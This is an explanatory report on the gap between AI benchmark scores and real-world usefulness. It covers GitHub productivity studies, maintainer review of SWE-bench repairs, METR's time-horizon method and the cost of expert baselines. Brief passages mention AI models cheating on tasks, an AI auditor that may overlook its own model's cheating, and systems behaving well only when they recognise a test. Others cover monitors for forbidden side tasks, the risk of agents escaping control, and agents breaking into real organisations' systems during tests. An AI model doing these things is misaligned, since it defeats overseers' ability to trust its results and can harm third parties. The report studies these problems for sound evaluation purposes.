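Researchers can use observational data to trace AI's effects further, from the code people write to the software that others use. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They did not compare adopters with current developers who appeared not to use AI, because some of them may use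 it without leaving a public trace.

The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

| Outcome | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
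| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A company that wants to know whether AI makes its developers more productive could get very different answers depending on which row it used. The team also looked at four app marketplaces. In most of them, the number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any.

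Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. AI can write more code, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by the factor

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output grows when the previous stage's output grows by 1 per cent, and σ describes how easily more of the earlier output can replace human work. The team estimates σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, multiplying one stage's output by 2.8 would raise the next stage's output by 24 per cent, and unlimited output would raise it by only 26 per cent.

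The team chose the value of σ to fit the decline, so the good fit doesn't prove that bottlenecks caused it. Much of the additional code may have been verbose or of little value, and the data contain no direct measure of quality. Matching can't remove every difference between adopters and others, since people may adopt a tool because they are about to start a big project. In a check for this problem, tools without AI had very small effects.

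The estimate for releases also rests on far fewer people. It leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. About 57,000 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent are in the analysis of commits, but only about 7,300 of them are in the analysis of releases. The 30 per cent figure therefore excludes any developers whom AI helped to publish software for the first time.

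The average of individual percentage gains can also be larger than the percentage gain in the total. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output grows by only 13 per cent. Demirer and colleagues average individual gains in this way, and the gains were larger for less active developers.

In other studies, too, the result depends on which outcome is measured. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of US developers' Python functions. According to the summary published with their data (2026), this use of AI increased code contributions by an estimated 3.6 per cent.

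Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. In the GitHub data, lines of code grew far more than any other outcome, which is a reason for caution. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by having AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each change to OpenAI's Codex software. This corrects for padded code if the estimates are good, but it still measures effort saved rather than value to users.

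### What experts reject

Software tests can check whether a repair works, but the people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts intact. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

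METR's figures imply that the models passed the automatic tests on an average of 56 per cent of the tasks, but that maintainers would have accepted their code on only about 21 per cent. Part of this gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, since they approved only 68 per cent of 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises the average to a little over 30 per cent and narrows the gap to 24 percentage points.

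The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human repairs. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the models' adjusted average between 26 and 38 per cent, still well below 56 per cent. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the automatic tests. This may exaggerate the gap, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that reject working repairs. However, when METR checked failed repairs for 27 tasks, it found that maintainers would have accepted a repair for only one task.

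The maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style and others because they did not fix the fault or broke other code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected repair. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

Automatic scoring is even harder for research, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading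 conference.

Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, and would have passed a test that scored only the engineering. They failed mainly in judgement. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

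The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The tool might have rejected a good paper too, so this doesn't show that it can recognise good research.

The graders knew that the papers were AI-written, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and had co-written the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Any of this could have affected their judgement, for example by making them harsher. But both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review for that reason. A repeat of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures. Two papers are too few to estimate how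 often agents would succeed, particularly at more routine research.

Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that reviewers accept.

Expert approval is a stand-in for the result that people want. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons in US primary schools, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. Models that agreed more with the observers did not agree more with the learning gains, and often agreed less. Combining several models made the match with learning worse. A close match was unlikely, because the models saw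 only text while the observers had watched videos, and because estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy. Still, a developer who tuned a model to agree with the observers could not assume it would identify the lessons from which pupils learn most.

### Late results and missing comparison groups

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. A trial that finds no effect can therefore be out of date when it is published, and a small one may also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

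This is a serious objection to using old trials as evidence about new models, but it doesn't make benchmark scores a better guide to real use. A new model's higher score shows that it does better on the benchmark, but not whether people achieve more with it, which is what the trial was meant to find out. Repeating the same trial with each generation of models would help most, because it would show whether outcomes improve along with scores.

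Such repetition is getting harder because fewer people are willing to work without AI. METR lost developers and tasks for this reason, and Demirer and colleagues had to look for comparisons in the previous year. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or a fixed set of tasks for everyone. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back those on which AI helps most, but they would bring back the artificial tasks that the first trial avoided. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would remove the selection of tasks, but it would put off even more developers and require a larger trial to detect the same effect.

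### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between tests and real use an "evaluation gap", meaning that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report also found that pre-release tests increasingly fail to reflect how systems behave after release. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's website, describes an emerging consensus across countries with very different AI policies that the gap needs to be closed promptly.

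The relation between test scores and performance in real use changes with the model, the task and the user, so evaluators cannot correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount. If performance in real use were always half the test score, the score would predict it perfectly. In METR's review, Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on 60 of 95 tasks and GPT-5 on 61, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality. A project's maintainers could not have used these test scores to decide which model to prefer.

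Evidence on how well scores predict outcomes is still limited because it requires both a score and an outcome for each of many models. METR's review has both for five models. The trials do not have outcomes for individual models because participants could switch between them, so the results show the effect of having access to AI tools in general. Such trials can show that high scores did not guarantee a benefit, but not whether a model with a higher score would have brought a larger benefit.

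The studies above mostly found less benefit than expected from the test scores, but a system may also do more harm in use than in a test, for instance if users give it better tools or if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. A developer can't use the laboratory trial to discount every worrying score, because the participants were novices who worked alone for eight weeks. A trained biologist with the same models might have got much more out of them.

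## The expertise evaluators need at the frontier

Trials and expert reviews require scarce skills, and the shortage may get worse as AI systems improve. The more capable a system is, the fewer people can write a task that it fails, solve that task themselves or tell a good answer from a bad one. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It is a useful case for checking whether measuring more capable systems requires more expertise, because METR has published its method, much of its data and one of its mistakes.

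### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so early models fail nearly everything and later ones solve nearly everything. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time that a skilled person needs. Their method has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that software can score. The first version had 170, ranging from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to trying to make a financial program run 30 times faster (8 hours).
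2. People with relevant experience attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task.

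The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. This is close to the formula of item response theory, except that an item's difficulty comes from human times and not from the models' own results.

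METR estimates the margin of error by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish a task much faster than people do. A model's horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research.

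### Whose time counts

Collecting the human baseline took far more labour than fitting the curve. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from the two sets that contain all the longer tasks. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

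In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety, METR researcher David Rein argues that timing random people would mean little because they don't do these tasks in real life. METR therefore looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the field. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that this hides part of the difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as people who can multiply work out 67 × 34, but far fewer people can solve the equation at all. Rein accepts the point and says that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure to get closer to something like the number of steps in a task. A long time horizon is therefore poor evidence that a model has rare knowledge, even though METR needs people with that knowledge to time the task.

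The result also depends heavily on how well the people being timed know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes.

METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if people failed because the work was hard. It excludes them because many failures had causes that don't apply to models. Some participants lacked the right background, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve they use for models to the human results and got a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially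 low, but it shows that whether a model has "passed human level" depends on who the humans were and what they were paid to do.

### Near the longest tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. It includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of these have measured human times, down from six. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A model that could solve exactly half of all possible tasks of that length would solve four or more of a random five about 19 per cent of the time, and one or none just as often.

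METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Since May 2026, METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

When a model's horizon lies beyond the longest available tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If a model solves 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks and there are no longer ones, its horizon is 9.8 hours with a slope (β) of 2, 12 hours with a β of 1 and 18 hours with a β of 0.5. The evaluator has to estimate β from the shorter tasks, which can have odd effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours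 to 9. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost always succeed on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. Its software included a penalty on steep curves, a common statistical device called regularization, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older ones less. The same note tries out other reasonable choices, and for Opus 4.6 they make a large difference:

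| Analysis | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors is necessary because human times vary so much. The note estimates that 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, observing how the horizon changed and extrapolating backwards. The note warns against putting much weight on the exact results.

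The fall on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that make up five of the 228. Opus 4.6 did very well on these five tasks, which moved the estimate by nearly five hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model may just be good at this kind of work.

All but the most extreme of these choices are defensible, and METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly gave results within its published error margins. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics. *How to game the METR plot* raises a similar concern about 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours and only 14 tasks covered that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could also have trained for them, perhaps unintentionally.

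This criticism weakens comparisons of individual models more than it weakens the finding that horizons have grown quickly, because the growth has been from seconds to hours. The exact pace is less certain. With the new tasks, METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Measuring dependable performance would be harder still. METR thinks that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent success would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. A model with a true success rate of 99 per cent would complete 300 tasks without a failure only 5 per cent of the time, so that is roughly the number needed for a perfect record to be good evidence of a success rate at least that high. The measurement would also require that far fewer than one task in a hundred be faulty. If 2 per cent were impossible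 to solve, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

### What an evaluation takes

Even specialists find it hard to write good tasks. When METR revised its first 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed 53, together 40 per cent of the set. Some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring programs contained errors.

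The expertise needed to check an answer varies a great deal. One of the hard tasks that Rein describes in the AXRP interview asks the model to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. A collision is two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Finding one takes knowledge of published attacks and the skill to adapt them, and Rein thinks that METR estimated the task's length without timing anyone. But anybody can check a solution by computing two fingerprints. When a mathematics problem has no such easy check, the checker needs nearly as much knowledge as the author, and FrontierMath shows that expert checkers still miss many errors. The growing need for expertise is therefore less of a constraint where evaluators can find tasks that are hard to do and easy to verify, though they are then tempted to measure only what is easy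 to verify.

Running the tests takes other skills. METR first sets up access to a new model and tries it on a small set of development tasks. At this stage, staff choose a scaffold. They also have to judge which failures have nothing to do with the model's ability, such as using the wrong format to call a tool, and correct them.

The software used to run the tests can also affect the results. When METR moved its tests from its own program to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, it tested five models on the same tasks with both programs. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old program.

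METR's main test consists of about 1,000 runs. In theory they take a day, but the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repairs. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people read the flagged transcripts and decide how to score them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR attributes gaps in its coverage to limited capacity, and in mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

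Evaluators also have to keep the tasks secret and the models contained. For an open model, METR looks for a provider that serves the model correctly and agrees to keep no copies of the requests. Containment matters more for agents that can attack other computers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Trials with human participants require expertise from another profession, since few machine-learning engineers are trained to run them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has more than 30 guidelines, many of them familiar from medical research. It recommends that researchers decide in advance which participants to exclude, have people who don't know the group assignments review any breach of the rules, and record participants' experience before assigning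 them to groups. According to the guidelines, the effect of AI is likely to depend most on how well participants know AI and the subject, so a team that doesn't measure these may miss its most important result.

### How long a test lasts

METR released its larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the set "nearly saturated". METR was investing heavily in hiring at the time.

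If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold in a year. If they double every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, they grow about seventeenfold. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a test would need tasks of roughly 110 to 275 hours, or three to seven weeks of full-time work, to stay useful for a year. Doubling the length of the longest task keeps the test useful for only three or four more months, and it doubles the time that every human attempt takes.

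METR calls task construction and human baselines "super expensive" without giving a figure, but Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report costs for *TasteVal*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose good experiments in AI research and draw the right conclusions from them. It has only eight tasks, each of which took about 30 hours to design and build. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, while one by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282. At their rate of $119 an hour for expert time, a single successful attempt at one of the 110- to 275-hour tasks would cost about $13,000 to $33,000, not counting failed attempts.

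The human comparison was out of date almost at once. Opus 5.5 matched the expert baseline's results with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline for each task is the best attempt among about three experts, so it might well have been stronger with ten.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks so that the best possible score lies far beyond what experts achieve, which lets the test keep ranking models that outperform people. The newest models are already compared with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and the results are converted back to human units. This keeps the scale usable, but an error in the original human baseline carries over into every later result.

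Other tests have become outdated just as fast. *Think Fast* (2026), published in June, estimates the time horizons of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored close to the maximum on the same tasks, so its horizon could only be placed somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour.

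Some of the work that goes into a test remains useful after the test is saturated. *Think Fast* reused the times that METR had collected from 140 people on its software tasks, so it needed no new timings for those tasks. Choosing suitable tasks can also reduce the need for experts. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Evaluators can presumably check the copy against the original program, which is much cheaper than paying experts to judge it.

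METR points out that a task that software can score is also useful for training models. To avoid inflated scores, evaluators would have to build more realistic tasks than developers do, usually with much less money.

### What official guidance asks for

Members of the International Network, the group of governments behind the *Best Practice* guide, met in San Diego in 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they build a test. Evaluators should also report uncertainty, explain how they got the best performance out of a model, and check transcripts for faults even when resources are short. They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that policymakers can understand them.

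Very few people can do all this alone. The list requires statisticians, software engineers, linguists and good writers, as well as experts in the subject being tested. NIST's report on generalized accuracy adds to these demands with its statistical models of items and systems. The network's members did not decide how to set priorities, and UK AISI lists this as an open question because evaluators "do not have unlimited finances, people and time".

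Guidance on human baselines is more specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers report how many people took part and their qualifications. For experts, this includes their field and their education or professional experience. Readers need these details to interpret "better than experts", because a toxicologist, for example, may be a novice at growing viruses. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but not consistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. Developers could fix much of this with little extra expertise by copying each other's best practice.

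*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* calls for an "ecosystem" that includes qualified examiners, and suggests learning from assurance in financial services. It does not say what would qualify an examiner. Accountancy has established exams to study for, but the methods of AI evaluation change faster than most professions revise a syllabus. The roadmap also counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies. These bodies can pool scarce skills through joint testing. Korea and Singapore recently finished joint tests of whether AI agents leak data.

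### Social scientists and subject experts

Some of the missing expertise lies outside computer science. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the definition of a concept from the instrument that measures it would let more people take part, since users and policymakers can discuss a definition without reading code. Different people are also suited to different steps. For example, sociolinguists may be best at recognising patterns of demeaning text in a model's outputs, and members of the groups concerned know from experience what demeans them. Crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training.

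Involving more disciplines will not necessarily bring agreement. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where participants heard provocative statements about AI and walked to the part of the room that matched their opinion. There was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether such systems have it. Some of the organisers have started a shared dictionary of terms like this, which should at least make it clearer when two laboratories use the same word for different things.

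Social scientists and subject experts also can't replace each other. A psychologist may notice that a test of olympiad problems is a poor test of mathematical research but be unable to tell whether a proof is correct, while a mathematician can check the proof but may never ask what the score is for. Evaluators need both kinds of expertise for the most capable systems. Subject experts are probably harder to find, because AI developers want to hire them too.

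### AI systems as evaluators

When experts are scarce, AI can do part of their work, and it already does. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, language models carried out the experiments, enforced the rules, and judged the originality of 540 of the submissions by searching the literature. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 checked every run for cheating, including Opus 5.5's own runs. It flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models, and people confirmed the cases it did flag.

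Having people check the flagged runs removes false alarms but does not reveal cheating that the auditor missed. Suppose two models each cheat in 10 of 100 runs, and one of them is also the auditor. It catches nine of the other model's cheats but only three of its own. People who read the 12 flagged runs will confirm them all, and the published rates will be 9 and 3 per cent. To find the eight missed cases, someone has to read runs that the auditor passed. If people read 60 of these at random and find no cheating, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the passed runs contain any. The zero for the leading models may well be correct, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks and prompts to discourage cheating, but it would be more convincing if a different company's model also audited the runs.

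An AI evaluator may also share the weaknesses it is meant to detect. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The best human participants measured the variation between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and an evaluator that did the same would mistake random variation for progress.

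METR has tested models that monitor other models for forbidden side tasks, and found that detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. The most capable model has no stronger model to monitor it. AI evaluators are most useful for work that people can spot-check, such as sorting 1,000 transcripts, and least useful for the final judgement on a model that is more capable than any available judge.

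### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators could also work inside the companies. Some questions are hard to answer from outside, such as what an unreleased model does with its developer's own tools. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents escape control within the companies that build them. Inside access would also help evaluators find out whether a developer had trained a model on the test, and give them more time before a release.

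Evaluators who depend on a company for access are less independent of it. Access can come with conditions, as when OpenAI approved the text of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says that its conclusions did not change. Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise the company, and readers can't tell whether this has happened. Their independence depends less on whether they work in the company's offices than on whether it can stop them from publishing or end their access when it dislikes a result.

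Government institutes rely less on developers' goodwill, but they still need some of it. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company that can leave such an agreement still has some control over who measures its models.
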